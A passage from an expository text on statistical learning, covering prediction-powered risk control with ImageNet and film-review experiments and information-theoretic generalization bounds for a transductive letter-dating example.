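Many systems have a setting that trades usefulness against risk. For example, an image classifier may return a set of plausible labels, with a threshold that determines the size of the set. The user wants small sets that miss the true label at most 15% of the time.

Risk control computes an upper confidence limit for the risk at each threshold, moving from cautious thresholds to bolder ones in an order fixed in advance. It stops as soon as a limit reaches 15% and keeps the last threshold that passed. No union bound is necessary, because the procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if it passes the earliest unsafe one in the sequence. That happens only if that threshold's confidence limit is wrong, which has probability at most $\delta$. Einbinder and colleagues show that the argument does not require the risk to be monotone in the threshold.

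With few labels, the procedure is very cautious. For 130 labelled images and 90% confidence, a threshold passes an exact binomial limit only if its sets miss at most 13 true labels, an observed rate of 10%. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use two versions of the limit, both based on the prediction-powered estimate.

The general version divides the unlabelled inputs into $n$ equal blocks and pairs each block with one labelled example. Each pair gives an unbiased estimate of the risk, and the $n$ estimates are independent. For a loss between 0 and 1, the estimates lie between −1 and 2, so Hoeffding's inequality would give an allowance three times as large as for labelled-only learning. The gain comes from lower variance, which does not affect Hoeffding's bound, so the method needs an inequality that uses the observed variance.

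For the 0–1 loss, the method replaces the correction $L-F$ with $\max(L-F,0)$, which cannot lower its expectation. Both parts of the estimate are then averages of zeros and ones, so each can be given an exact binomial confidence limit. With few labels, most of the allowed failure probability should go to the labelled part. Einbinder and colleagues used 0.09 for the labelled part and 0.01 for the unlabelled part.

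Einbinder and colleagues tested both versions on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes, using a network with about 81% accuracy to supply the missing labels. The 0–1 version did best with few labels and the general one with more. Treating the network's labels as correct broke the guarantee. A limit based on the normal approximation also broke it when there were only 130 labels, because the miss rate exceeded 15% in 18% of the runs and the guarantee allows 10%. When they replaced some of the network's wrong labels with true ones, the sets became smaller, and the guarantee held at every level of accuracy.

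In a second test, a language model read film reviews and stopped as soon as it was confident enough, while the procedure limited the loss of accuracy from stopping early. With 300 labels, the 0–1 version allowed earlier stopping than labelled-only calibration at most points in the text, but it no longer had an advantage with 4,000. The general version never stopped early with 300 labels but did better than labelled-only calibration with 4,000.

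### Certificates for a given set of inputs

The archivists need to bound the average loss on only the 9,500 letters they want to date. The earlier bound for a finite class contained the number of hypotheses. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning and its Applications* shows that mutual information can replace that number. Because the collection of letters is fixed, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the learned hypothesis $\hat h$ and $Z$, the random choice of which letters have dates.

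For a fixed hypothesis and a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss on the undated letters minus that on the dated ones is sub-Gaussian with parameter $(1+n/m)/(2\sqrt n)$. The Donsker–Varadhan argument then limits the expected gap by

$$\Big(1+\frac nm\Big)\sqrt{\frac{I(\hat h;Z)}{2n}}.$$

Information the learner extracts from the scans alone does not add to $I(\hat h;Z)$, because the scans are the same whichever letters have dates. Suppose the learner sorts all 10,000 scans into two groups by handwriting and uses the 500 dates only to decide which group is older. This decision has two possible outcomes, so the information is at most $\ln2$ and the expected gap is at most 0.028. If the learner instead uses the dates to choose among 1,000 hypotheses, the expected gap is at most 0.087.

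These figures are averages over the random choice of letters, whereas the earlier 0.105 held with 95% confidence for any one choice.
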